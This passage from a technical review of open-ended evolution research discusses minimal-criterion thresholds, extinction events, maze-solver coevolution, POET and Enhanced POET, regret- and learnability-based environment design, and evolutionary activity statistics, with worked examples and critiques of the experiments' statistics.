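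The proportion of creatures that pass is a poor guide to how strict a criterion is because, as Soros and colleagues point out, many creatures can satisfy even a very strict one. This happened in their strict runs, where the population got better at planting but hardly changed in other ways. A designer therefore needs to measure both skill and variety. The threshold is probably too strict if skill improves while variety stays low, and it is too lax if variety is high but the ability to pass declines. Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run may compensate for a threshold that is too strict, but recommend relaxing it when time is limited.

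A program can also adjust the threshold automatically. In *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), organisms have to satisfy limits on energy and resources, and the program tightens or loosens these limits to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. It also selects among viable organisms on several measures, such as energy efficiency, and reintroduces old genomes from an archive when novelty falls. Sharma counted a run as active if at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. She phased out the external fitness function during twelve runs of 10,000 generations each, and seven stayed active without it. Versions with fixed limits did worse, and without the automatic adjustment more than 90% of runs failed.

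With only twelve runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 83%. The organisms' complexity also levelled off in every successful run. This is a risk with any controller that monitors only how many organisms pass, because a population can pass at the right rate without producing anything more complex.

Sharma also tested something close to the second Chromaria condition. She let organisms secrete a lasting chemical into their surroundings in ten runs, and compared these with ten runs in which organisms incurred the same penalty but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, behaviour was equally complex in both sets of runs, because the organisms had not evolved any response to the chemical. Changing the environment is evidently not enough. In Chromaria, each new body directly changes which organisms can plant, but the chemical had no comparable effect on reproduction.

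Another option is to let a second evolving population set the test, as Brant and Stanley did with mazes and solvers.

### Survival by luck

All these thresholds make reproduction depend on some ability. *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) instead studies a survival criterion that depends on luck. It examines whether random mass extinctions increase evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce descendants that differ from their ancestors.

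In the first, very abstract model, an organism consists of a position on a grid of 401 by 401 niches and a number for its evolvability, which is the chance that it moves to a neighbouring niche in a given generation. Offspring inherit this number with occasional small mutations. Each niche holds a limited population, and outsiders cannot enter a full one. The program kills everything outside five randomly chosen niches every 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 generations, or at random intervals within that range.

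In 50 runs without extinctions, average evolvability stopped rising after about 2,000 generations, when the grid was full. With extinctions, it kept rising, and more frequent extinctions produced higher final values.

The five survivors of each extinction are chosen at random, which does not favour evolvable organisms. A lineage that occupies 40% of the niches can expect to have two of the five survivors, which is again 40%. Selection happens afterwards, when the survivors refill the grid and lineages that change niche more often spread faster. These lineages then occupy more niches at the next extinction, so they can expect to have more of the survivors. Without extinctions, the grid fills only once, and after that high evolvability brings no advantage.

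This explanation depends on the rule that no newcomer can enter a full niche. Lehman and Miikkulainen justify the rule on the grounds that occupied niches are difficult to invade in nature, but it makes stagnation in the control almost inevitable. If newcomers could sometimes displace residents, evolvability might keep increasing without extinctions.

Lehman and Miikkulainen then evolved neural networks for a wheeled robot in a maze and for a two-legged walking robot. Here a robot's niche was the grid square where it ended its trial. Extinctions occurred every 300, 600 or 900 generations or at random intervals, and again spared five niches. Each condition had 60 runs. To estimate a robot's evolvability, they generated 200 mutants of it and counted the different niches the mutants reached. For both robots, evolvability after 5,000 generations was significantly higher in every extinction condition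 than in the control.

The results for performance were less consistent. Only extinctions every 600 generations significantly improved average performance on both tasks, though no extinction condition did significantly worse than the control. The best walker from the runs with extinctions every 300 generations was the best overall and walked almost twice as far as the best one in the control, but this compares only one robot from each set of 60 runs. Lehman and Miikkulainen acknowledge that the interval may need tuning and that their extinctions were far more frequent and severe than natural ones. In the abstract model, milder extinctions still increased evolvability, but by less.

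*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* links extinctions to modularity, the degree to which a network consists of separable parts. In its model, several local populations evolve towards different goals, and some occasionally die out. Newcomers adapt to the vacant places mainly by recombining genomes from different populations. The theory predicts that rarer extinctions lead to less modular networks and more specialised species.

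In the robot experiments, an individual's death did not depend on how well it performed, yet repeated extinctions made later generations more adaptable and sometimes more capable. The benefit came from the niches that the deaths left vacant. An algorithm might get the same benefit by moving the displaced robots into an archive instead of deleting them, but the experiments did not test this.

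## Experiments in which problems and solvers evolve together

Creatures in Chromaria changed the colours that later creatures could match, but the test was always to match a colour. Brant and Stanley wanted tests that could become more complex. They also wanted to do without the experimenter's description of behaviour and the archive, two parts of novelty search that natural evolution does not use. In 2017, they investigated whether two coevolving populations could produce diverse, working solutions with only a threshold for reproduction in each.

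In minimal criterion coevolution (MCC), a solver can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one solver solves it. The solvers are neural networks evolved with NEAT, a method that can add neurons and connections as well as adjust existing ones.

Coevolution usually involves a score. Wang and colleagues explain that competitive versions reward individuals for how they perform against others, and cooperative versions reward them for how well their team does. A maze in MCC gets no reward for being difficult. The program deletes it if no solver can finish it, and a maze that every solver finishes reproduces on the same terms as one that only a single solver can finish.

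This avoids disengagement, in which one side gets too far ahead for the other to learn from it. All the losers then get the same score, so a ranking cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Caring versus Sharing* studies a remedy, which is to moderate the "virulence" of the parasites, the side that sets the tests, so that they gain less from defeating their opponents completely. This kept the scores varied and made the search less likely to get stuck in a mediocre stable state. MCC goes further by requiring that a maze be beaten at least once. But both populations could keep meeting its criteria indefinitely without improving.

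### One round by hand

The two criteria do not specify how to start the populations, choose parents or make room for newcomers. A simple version of the algorithm, with a queue like Chromaria's for each population, would work as follows:

1. Fill the queues with mazes and solvers that already pass, which may mean starting with very simple mazes.
2. Draw parents from each queue by lot, regardless of how well they perform, and make mutated copies of them.
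3. Test each new solver in the current mazes until it solves one, and test the current solvers in each new maze until one of them solves it.
4. Add the newcomers that pass to the back of their queue and delete the others.
5. If a queue is now too long, remove its oldest members, even if they would still pass. Then return to step 2.

Suppose mazes A and B and solvers P and Q are already in the queues. Maze C is a new copy of B with an extra wall that creates a dead end, and solver R is a new mutant of Q. The table shows what would happen in every pairing.

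| Solver | Maze A | Maze B | Maze C (new) | May the solver reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | exits in 90 steps | exits in 150 steps | stuck in the dead end | yes |
| Q | exits in 280 steps | hits a wall | hits a wall | yes |
| R (new) | hits a wall | hits a wall | hits a wall | no |
| May the maze reproduce? | yes | yes | no | |

P solves two mazes, while Q solves only one and takes three times as long as P, but both are equally likely to become parents. The program deletes R and C. If P later has a child that can back out of dead ends, C will already be gone, and a similar maze would have to arise again by mutation. If the child had been born earlier, C would have passed. The order of mutations therefore affects which mazes the search can build on.

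Only P can solve maze B. If P's time in the queue ends before it has a child that can also solve B, B's offspring will probably fail, because they will resemble a maze that no remaining solver can complete. A population can lose a difficult maze this way even though nothing was wrong with the maze.

### What happened in the mazes

In the 2017 experiment, the mazes became more complex and the networks evolved to solve them. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them. Brant and Stanley concluded that MCC was a viable way to search without an objective and a step towards genuinely open-ended algorithms. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites the experiment as showing that such a search needs no handcrafted fitness function or description of behaviour.

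This spares the experimenter from guessing which differences in behaviour matter. But the experimenter still makes important choices, such as what counts as solving a maze, how a genome encodes a maze's walls, and which mutations are possible. Some of these choices could by themselves make the mazes more complex. For example, if the first mazes are nearly empty, random changes can hardly make them simpler. Wang and colleagues object that complexity in MCC can arise only through drift.

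The criterion may even favour simpler mazes. Suppose half of all mutations add a wall and the other half remove one. If the current solvers can solve every maze that loses a wall but only 40% of those that gain one, then out of 100 new mazes the program keeps 50 with a wall removed and 20 with a wall added. Mutations would have to add walls more than 2.5 times as often as they remove them for most of the kept mazes to be more complex. The population might still spread towards greater complexity from a simple start, but the criterion would slow that spread.

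A useful control would mutate the mazes in the same way but keep all of them, whether or not any agent could solve them. The mazes would probably become complex faster than in MCC, and many would have no route to the exit. If so, the criterion keeps the mazes solvable as they grow, which makes them usable as a curriculum, but it does not drive their growth.

Growth in the solvers' networks would be just as hard to interpret. A LessWrong post, *if this is just bloat why did the sham controls stay flat*, describes agents that evolved in a world whose terrain and physical structure mutated alongside them. They grew to 467 internal nodes but behaved like control agents with 52. Agents stayed small in the sham controls, which also ran the coevolution software. The post gives no clear explanation for this, and the experiment does not appear to have used MCC's criteria. Though informal, the report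 illustrates why a larger network is weak evidence of greater ability. In MCC, the better evidence is that the solvers reached the exits of more complex mazes.

Brant later changed the maze domain so that mazes could expand without a fixed limit. Under the original limit, any run would eventually have exhausted the ways to make a maze more complicated. Removing the limit satisfies the last of the four conditions that Soros and Stanley tried to build into Chromaria. It also makes levelling off more informative, because maze size can no longer explain it.

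He also applied MCC to robots by evolving bodies together with the controllers that move them. The body replaces the maze as the problem, and the controller has to make it move. The bodies became more complex and the controllers could still move them, which is evidence that the method does not depend on anything specific to mazes. Bodies and controllers also have to fit each other closely, since a change in leg length can ruin a working gait. But the experimenter still chose the criterion for success in advance, and neither population can replace locomotion with another way to survive and reproduce.

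### Crowding in easy mazes

The requirement to solve at least one maze becomes easier to meet as the number of mazes grows. Suppose a new solver has a 10% chance of solving any given maze, and that its results in different mazes are independent. With $m$ mazes, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - 0.9^m$$

If a solver has an independent 10% chance of solving each maze, its chance of solving at least one is 65% with 10 mazes and 99.5% with 50, even though no maze has become easier. The real increase would be smaller, because related mazes have similar layouts and a solver that fails in one will often fail in the others. Still, enlarging the maze population to encourage variety may also weaken the test.

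One very easy maze could weaken it much more. If almost any network can solve that maze, almost any network can reproduce, even if mutations have destroyed its ability to solve the others. The population could then lose the ability to solve harder mazes, as Chromaria's creatures lost the ability to plant when reproduction no longer depended on it. The harder mazes would be left without solvers, and the offspring of those mazes would start to fail as well.

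In *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, Brant and Stanley (2020) addressed crowding by limiting how many solvers could use each maze to qualify for reproduction. If there are 40 mazes and each can support five solvers, at most 200 solvers can qualify, and only five of them can do so through the easiest maze. The others have to solve a different maze. Brant and Stanley found that this limit kept the population diverse without the program having to measure how different the genomes were.

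In the earlier example, a limit of one solver per maze makes the result depend on which solver uses which maze. If P qualifies through maze A, Q cannot qualify, because A is the only maze it can solve. If P qualifies through B instead, both pass. A solver can therefore fail because another has taken the only maze it can solve, even if its own ability has not changed. Solvers compete for mazes, but the competition does not favour the better navigator, because if Q qualified through A first, P could not displace it even by finishing in a third of the time.

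The limit also rewards being different, because once the popular mazes are full, a new solver can pass only by doing something that fewer solvers can do. Novelty search creates a similar pressure by measuring distances between behaviours, but the resource limit needs no such measurement. In this respect it is closer to how a crowded habitat might favour an animal that can eat something else. The later version of MCC is therefore a weaker test of whether a threshold is sufficient by itself, because it combines the threshold with a penalty for crowding.

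An earlier dispute shows how easily these effects can be confused. Juillé and Pollack evolved cellular automata, rows of simple cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours' states, to judge whether most cells in a starting pattern were on. They evolved the starting patterns too, and credited this coevolution for their success. But their method also used resource sharing, which gives a larger part of a limited reward to automata that solve problems few others can solve. *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* points out that a somewhat different version of coevolution, used alone, had failed to produce effective strategies for the same task. This gives some reason to suspect that resource sharing, or its combination with coevolution, was responsible for the success.

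Under resource sharing, each maze in the example might be worth one point, divided among the solvers that can solve it. P would get half a point for A and a full point for B, while Q would get only half a point for A, so P would have a better chance of reproducing. In MCC with a limit, P and Q would have an equal chance of reproducing if each found a maze that had not reached its limit. The two methods encourage variety for a similar reason, but resource sharing also favours the more capable solver in this case. To find out how much of MCC's diversity comes from coevolution, an experimenter would need to compare runs with fixed mazes and a limit on their use, runs with evolving mazes and no limit, and runs with both evolving mazes and a limit.

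### Variety without mastery

Once a solver passes, MCC does not reward further improvement. A network that takes every wrong turn before it reaches the exit is as likely to reproduce as one that goes straight there. Wang and colleagues note that niches and solutions therefore multiply without any pressure to master a niche, so the best possible performance in each maze never appears. A time limit on the trial would remove the slowest solvers, but it would not distinguish between the rest.

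Selection also doesn't favor versatile solvers. A hundred mazes could each have a different specialist, making the population look much more capable than any of its members. This is a serious limitation if the goal is general intelligence. The obvious remedy is to require each solver to solve at least two mazes, but under the earlier assumption of a 10% chance per maze, this would reduce the share of new solvers that pass with 10 mazes from 65% to 26%. Some of the excluded solvers might be the only ones able to solve an unusual maze. Strict thresholds caused the same problem in Chromaria, where they improved a skill but reduced variety.

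The maze experiment fits both Clune's view of competition within niches and Lehman and Stanley's view of thresholds. Solvers and mazes diversified, which supports Lehman and Stanley, but solvers were under no pressure to solve a maze well, which is the weakness that concerned Clune. The two views conflict only if variety eventually depends on mastery, for example if a solver has to become very good at one maze before its descendants can attempt a harder one.

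The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can generate varied problems and solutions without measuring novelty or ranking performance. It is weaker evidence that a survival criterion drives the process. The mazes also diversified under the same rule, although they do not act, learn or try to avoid anything. The criterion can affect them only through which layouts the program copies, and the same may be true of the solvers.

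## Experiments in which environments are generated alongside their agents

In maze coevolution, selection put no pressure on a solver to improve once it could finish one maze. Wang and colleagues designed POET to add that pressure. POET keeps a threshold for new environments, and it also gives each environment its own agent and trains it there for as long as the environment stays active. This combines the threshold that Lehman and Stanley favoured with the competition within niches that Clune wanted.

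The environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. A small neural network drives the motors in its hips and knees, using ten rangefinders and 14 readings of the body's position and movement. The robot gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 for a fall. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. A short list of numbers sets the height of each course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its stairs, and the roughness of its ground. Mutation changes some of these numbers slightly.

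### How POET generates and filters courses

A run starts with flat ground and a random network. The program then repeats three operations, the first and third only at intervals:

1. It creates new courses by mutating existing ones.
2. It trains every agent a little on its own course.
3. It tries every agent on every other course, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

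In each training step, the program tests 512 slightly altered copies of a network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well. In the third operation, which Wang and colleagues call transfer, a network from one course may compete on another, either as it is or after one training step on the new course.

The thresholds belong to the first operation. A course may have children once its agent scores at least 200 on it, which usually means that the robot can reach the end. The program draws parents at random from the eligible courses, makes up to 512 children, and gives each child a copy of its parent's agent. In the paper's pseudocode, the children then go through these steps:

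1. The program deletes every child on which the copied agent scores below 50 or above 300.
2. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, comparing each child's list of numbers with the five most similar lists among current and past courses.
3. Starting with the most novel child, it tries all the current agents on the course and keeps the best.
4. It applies the 50–300 window again, using the best agent's score, and admits the child if it passes. It stops when it has admitted the maximum number of newcomers.
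5. If there are now more than 20 active courses, it removes the oldest.

In the pseudocode, novelty determines which children enter first, but in one passage of the main text, the lowest-scoring children enter first. The later paper *Enhanced POET* also uses novelty.

Suppose an agent scores 240 on a course with low stumps, so the course may reproduce. The course has three children, but there is room for only two of them.

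| Child | Change from the parent | Parent's agent scores | Best agent scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slightly rougher ground | 270 | 310 | deleted as too easy |
| B | gaps as well as stumps | 90 | 150 | admitted |
| C | higher stumps and much rougher ground | 20 | not tested | deleted as too hard |

B and A both pass the first check, and the program tests B first because it is more novel. An agent from another course has learned to cross gaps and scores 150 on B, so B joins the population with a copy of that agent. A looked suitable for its parent's agent, but it is too easy for another agent. The program deletes C before the second check, although some other agent might have scored 130 on it. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment* (Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette, 2021) describes a version that tries every agent on a new course before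 applying the window, which would save C in that case.

### Unsolved courses and old age

No agent can solve course B when it joins the population. Minimal criterion coevolution would delete it for that reason, but in POET a score above 50 counts as a sign that an agent could learn the course with practice. In the main experiment, counting from when a course first appeared, agents took an average of 638 iterations to solve one that Wang and colleagues classed as challenging and 2,178 to solve an extremely challenging one.

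The score is only a rough guide to what an agent can learn. A robot could score above 50 by walking across an easy stretch and stopping at an obstacle it will never cross. The window also requires a score that rewards partial progress, rather than a simple pass or fail.

POET admits unsolved courses but doesn't let them reproduce until their agents score 200. This prevents a hopeless course from filling the population with equally hopeless descendants. POET has therefore loosened the rule for joining the population more than the rule for reproducing.

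When the program needs room for a new course, it always removes the oldest one, whether an agent mastered that course long ago or has made no progress on it. The number of courses kept at once and the rate at which new ones are added therefore determine how long an agent has to learn. Stensby and colleagues, for example, kept 20 courses and added at most two every 40 generations, so each new course lasted at least 400 generations.

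POET replaces agents much more readily than courses. An agent loses its place as soon as another scores higher on its course, even if it can already solve that course. POET also removes an agent when it retires the agent's course, unless a copy is already on another course. It selects agents by ranking their scores on each course, but selects courses mainly by thresholds, using novelty to choose among those that pass.

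### Training without POET

Wang and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training could solve the courses that POET had produced. They took one course with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, and trained new agents five times on each, for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, compared with more than 230 for POET's agents. On two further courses, the best scores were 24.0 and 19.2. The new agents typically walked up to an obstacle and froze, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. Standing still scored higher than any small change tried in training, so they never learned to get past the obstacles.

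The second control tested whether an agent only needed to train on easier courses first. The agent started on flat ground, and whenever it scored 200, the control raised some of the obstacle settings by one mutation step, until they reached those of a chosen POET course. Each attempt had as much training as POET had used along that course's line of ancestors.

For this experiment, Wang and colleagues classified courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard hard version of the walking task. A challenging course met one condition and an extremely challenging course met all three. The curriculum often reached the challenging courses but fell well short of the harder ones.

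This is good evidence that a steady increase in difficulty was not enough here. It is weaker evidence that POET learns a given task more efficiently, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. The training budget also excluded the training POET had done on branches that led elsewhere. A fairer test of efficiency would fix the targets in advance and count all the training in the run. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

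### What transfer adds

In one run, the robot on the original flat course learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, this course produced a child course with small stumps, where the agent inherited the same gait. That agent kept stumbling until, after several hundred more iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of it replaced the kneeling robot on the flat course. With further training there, the copy scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling robot when trained for 3,000 iterations without transfer.

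The robot would not have learned to stand up on flat ground alone, because small changes to its kneeling gait didn't help. The stumps helped it learn to stand, even though its own course had none. A curriculum that only moves to harder courses would miss this improvement, because it never sends an agent back to an easier one.

To find out how much transfer mattered overall, Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer disabled. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, while each of the three normal runs solved some. However, disabling transfer also reduced the amount of training per iteration, because POET normally gives visiting agents a training step on each course they try. Some of the benefit may come from this extra training.

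In the normal runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts per run to find a better agent for a course succeeded. Many of those successes were probably due to noise, because scores vary between trials and an agent from another course needed only one good result to replace the current agent. *Enhanced POET* made the rule stricter by requiring the new agent to beat the current agent's best score from its last five evaluations, both before and after a training step. The share of current agents that were replaced fell from 50% to 22%. The program still solved courses of the same variety and difficulty, with about 20% less computation.

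### How strong the statistics are

The main experiment had three runs of up to 25,200 iterations. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores (roughly 61,000 core-hours), which explains why there were so few.

Some of the reported significance levels make the evidence look stronger than three runs can be. To compare POET with and without transfer, Wang and colleagues generated 3,000 sample courses and measured how far each was from the nearest course that POET had solved. The test gave a p-value below $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$. But the 3,000 measurements all depend on the same few runs, so they are not independent evidence about what another run would do. If each run counts once, there are three results on each side. Even if every normal run beats every run without transfer, a two-sided rank test can give nothing lower than

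$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.1$$

The comparison with direct training has a different problem, which is that the test treated POET's single score on each course as the average POET would achieve, while direct training had five results per course. This hardly matters when the scores are as far apart as 39.6 and 230. In the curriculum experiment, another test checked whether the average distance between the target and the closest course the control solved was greater than zero. A distance can't be negative, so the average will be above zero unless every attempt succeeds. The test therefore adds little to the fact that many attempts failed.

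None of these controls removes the 50–300 window. They show that POET can solve courses that ordinary training cannot, and that transfer probably contributes a great deal. If the program admitted new courses at random, it would presumably waste many places on impossible or trivial ones, but these results don't show how much that would slow it down.

### Enhanced POET

The original POET measured novelty by comparing obstacle settings. This works for stumps and gaps, but a researcher would have to design another measure for a different kind of environment. Comparing settings can also count two environments as different when the difference has no effect on how agents behave.

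*Enhanced POET* measures how different two courses are by comparing how the agents rank on each. The program runs all current and archived agents on each course and limits extreme scores, so that differences between hopeless failures, or between easy successes, don't count. It then converts the scores into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

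With three agents, suppose flat ground puts them in the order (0.5, 0, −0.5). The third agent walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg is an advantage and the order becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the courses is

$$\sqrt{(0.5+0.5)^2 + 0^2 + (-0.5-0.5)^2} \approx 1.41$$

A third course would have a distance of zero from flat ground if the agents ranked in the same order on both, however different the terrain looked. When the team tried this measure on the original courses, POET produced the same variety and difficulty but needed 82% more computation. The extra computation seems worthwhile because the measure doesn't depend on specific terrain features such as stumps.

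It also allowed richer terrain. A second neural network now generates each course, taking a horizontal position as input and outputting the height of the ground there. Mutations can add neurons and connections to this network, so the landscapes can start out flat or gently sloping and later develop irregular detail at many scales, without being limited to a fixed list of obstacles.

The controls gave much the same result as before. The team divided each of five runs into early, middle and late parts and took the course with the lowest initial score from each part. They tried two training methods on these 15 courses, using each method both directly and with a curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to its final shape. These attempts had as much simulation time as POET had used on a course and its ancestors, including transfer attempts. They solved many of the early courses but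 did much worse than POET on the late ones, and direct training solved none of those.

However, POET's agents were specialists. When the team tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, most did poorly on courses other than their own, including many older and presumably easier ones.

### ANNECS and the plateau

ANNECS, the same paper's measure of progress, counts the courses that meet two conditions:

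1. When the program creates it, the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far in the run, including archived ones.
2. Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes courses that an earlier agent could handle, so a system can't raise its count by forgetting old skills and relearning them. The second excludes impossible courses. If a run creates 100 courses, 30 fail the first condition, and no agent ever solves 20 of the others, ANNECS is 50.

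On this measure, the original POET kept pace with Enhanced POET at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though its growth slowed slightly after 30,000. The figures are medians of five runs. An Enhanced POET run used 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 cores, or about 216,000 core-hours.

The team attributed the original POET's plateau to its terrain, since a few types of obstacle can combine in only so many useful ways. This is plausible, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of terrain, because the novelty measure and the transfer rule changed too. They attributed the slight slowdown in Enhanced POET to increasingly hard courses, on which agents took longer to reach the score that allows a course to reproduce. They also expected the count to stop rising eventually, because there must be a limit to what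 a two-legged robot can physically cross.

A rising count shows that the program keeps finding courses that its existing agents can't yet handle but later learn to. The courses may not be getting more complex, though, because the agents are specialists, and a course might be new to all of them without being harder than the ones they know.

The paper also considers the objection that POET might be little more than a random walk through possible problems. It answers that the agents learn meaningful skills, such as bracing for a landing after a long fall, which no other method seems able to teach from scratch. This is a good reason to think the results have value, but it would take another control to show how much a random choice among learnable courses would have achieved.

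### Other games, bodies and brains

*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (Dharna, Togelius and Soros, 2020) applied POET's method to two simple video games. In one, the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding or killing monsters. Points come too rarely in such games for POET's test of suitable difficulty, a score between 50 and 300, to work, so the researchers replaced it with two others: an agent that moves at random must fail the level, and a search program that plans ahead must be able to win it.

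This test guarantees that a level is possible, but gives little indication of whether the neural networks can learn it. Networks solved 85% of the playable levels in one game and 64% in the key-and-door game, but only about 13% when the key-and-door levels could have several doors. This was partly due to the scoring, because an agent could score more by killing monsters than by reaching the door. When Dharna and colleagues rewarded only winning quickly and staying alive, the share of levels solved in the version with several doors rose to 29%.

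Retiring levels by age also tended to remove the simplest ones first, because mutations added complexity more often than they removed it. The population gradually filled with levels that were solvable but too hard to learn. POET's window would have rejected many of these, because it measures difficulty against the agents that would have to learn them.

Stensby and colleagues kept POET's thresholds but evolved the length and width of the robot's legs along with its controller. The body usually stops changing once the controller has adapted to it. Over ten runs of each method, POET maintained a greater variety of bodies than either a flat course or a hand-designed curriculum that rotated through five kinds of terrain. But the robots from the hand-designed curriculum did best on the most difficult unfamiliar courses. They faced a different obstacle every few generations, while a POET agent could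 settle into one course. The runs were too short for POET to produce very difficult courses, so a longer experiment might have turned out differently.

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, suspected that agents with fixed-size networks would eventually be unable to solve harder courses. In their version of Enhanced POET, the number of novel courses solved began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. It kept rising steadily when the agents' networks could grow and groups of similar networks could move between courses.

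Their explanation may be wrong. The best-performing agents generally had fewer neurons than the fixed-size ones, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to have held the others back. The growing networks also used a different training method and many more evaluations. Each version was run only twice, and each run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours.

The experiment suggests that transfer helps only if the program chooses which agents to move. Versions with no transfer did poorly, and so did versions that moved agents at random. This evidence is tentative at best, because Nasir and colleagues ran each version only twice and stopped some runs early.

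### From a threshold to regret

Other researchers kept the idea of generating environments at the right difficulty but replaced the threshold with a score. They call the field unsupervised environment design. Its central quantity is regret, the gap between how well an agent does on a level and how well the best possible agent would do there. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) defines it as

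$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the level's settings, $\pi$ for the agent's policy, and $\pi^*_\theta$ for the best policy on that level. $U$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards weighted less.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. On a trivial level, the agent gets 0.95 and the best possible result is 1, so regret is 0.05. On an impossible level, both are 0, so regret is 0. On a hard but possible level, the agent gets 0.2 and the best possible result is 0.9, so regret is 0.7. A generator that favors high-regret levels will avoid both trivial and impossible ones, as POET's window does, but without anyone having to choose limits such as 50 and 300.

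Training becomes a game in which a teacher chooses levels to maximise regret and a student learns to minimise it. If the game reaches a point where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student can solve every solvable level. This is a stronger guarantee than POET offers, but training may not reach that point.

Nobody knows the best possible result on a new level, so PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains a second agent and uses its result as an estimate. The generator's reward is the amount by which the second agent outperforms the first, so an impossible level earns nothing. As the first agent learns the simple levels, the generator has to find more complex ones to maintain the gap. Agents trained this way did better on unfamiliar levels than agents trained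 on random levels or against a generator trained only to make them fail. The estimate is too low when the second agent performs poorly. If that agent gets 0.3 on the hard level in the example, the estimated regret is 0.1, and the generator gets too little reward for a very useful level.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which is closer to POET in that it mutates existing levels. Unlike POET, it trains a single agent and favours the levels on which that agent's estimated regret is highest. In ten runs on POET's walking task, ACCEL produced levels of comparable complexity with a fraction of the computation. It had no reward for novelty, so at least in this domain, favouring high-regret levels was enough to make levels more complex.

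The comparison between POET and ACCEL isn't exact, because POET stores the random seed for each course, so an agent has to master only one layout, while ACCEL keeps drawing new layouts from the same settings. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also describes the two methods as in some sense opposite, because POET looks for many specialists and ACCEL trains one generalist. ACCEL's success shows that a generator can do without POET's window of acceptable scores, but it doesn't show whether that window or a regret score works better. Testing this would require running POET with a regret score in place of the window and everything else unchanged.

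### From regret to learnability

Later work found problems with the usual estimates of regret. According to *SPADE* (2026), a 2024 study showed that two common estimates tracked an agent's success rate more closely than its true regret. The study proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. For a level that an agent either solves or fails, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) gives the formula as

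$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

Selecting levels by learnability is very close to POET's original idea. Requiring a learnability of at least 0.16 is the same as requiring a success rate between 20% and 80%. POET treats all courses inside such a window as equally suitable and then prefers the most novel, whereas the newer methods prefer those nearest the middle. The newer methods rank levels by how much an agent might learn from them, so defeating every agent does not raise a level's rank.

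Sampling for Learnability, the method that uses this score, also works without inheritance between levels. As *DiscoGen* (2026) describes it, the method generates a large batch of random levels, tests the agent on all of them, and trains it on a mixture of the highest-scoring levels and new random ones. It often did better than the older regret estimates, so a useful curriculum evidently doesn't require a population of surviving environments.

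Random sampling works only if random levels are learnable reasonably often. If one level in 20 is suitable, a batch of 1,000 will contain about 50. If only one in a million is, the batch will almost certainly contain none. When suitable levels are that rare, mutating levels that the agent has recently learned is a much more promising way to find them. This is the argument for letting a course reproduce only after its agent has reached a score of 200.

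## How open-endedness is measured

ANNECS works only for systems that generate problems together with agents to solve them. To compare POET with Chromaria, or either with life on Earth, researchers need measures that depend less on how a system works. They have proposed several since the early 1990s, and each can miss real innovation or count something trivial as innovation.

### Counting what lasts

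The most established measure, evolutionary activity, assumes that useful innovations tend to last, because the organisms that carry them leave descendants. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) defined a set of statistics that require only a record of what existed and when.

The researcher first decides what to count as a component. It could be a gene, a whole genotype or a taxonomic family, as long as it can appear, persist and go extinct. Each component $i$ has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists:

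$$a_i(t) = \sum_{k \le t} \Delta_i(k)$$

Here $\Delta_i(k)$ is 1 if the component exists at step $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, so a component's activity is simply its age. Extinct components drop out of the statistics. Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present. The sum of their counters is the total cumulative activity, and dividing it by diversity gives the mean:

$$A_{\text{cum}}(t) = \sum_i a_i(t) \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{cum}}(t) = \frac{A_{\text{cum}}(t)}{D(t)}$$

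New activity includes only components whose age lies between two limits:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\, a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

The lower limit, $a_0$, is the age at which survival starts to count as evidence that a component is useful. A component older than the upper limit, $a_1$, is no longer new.

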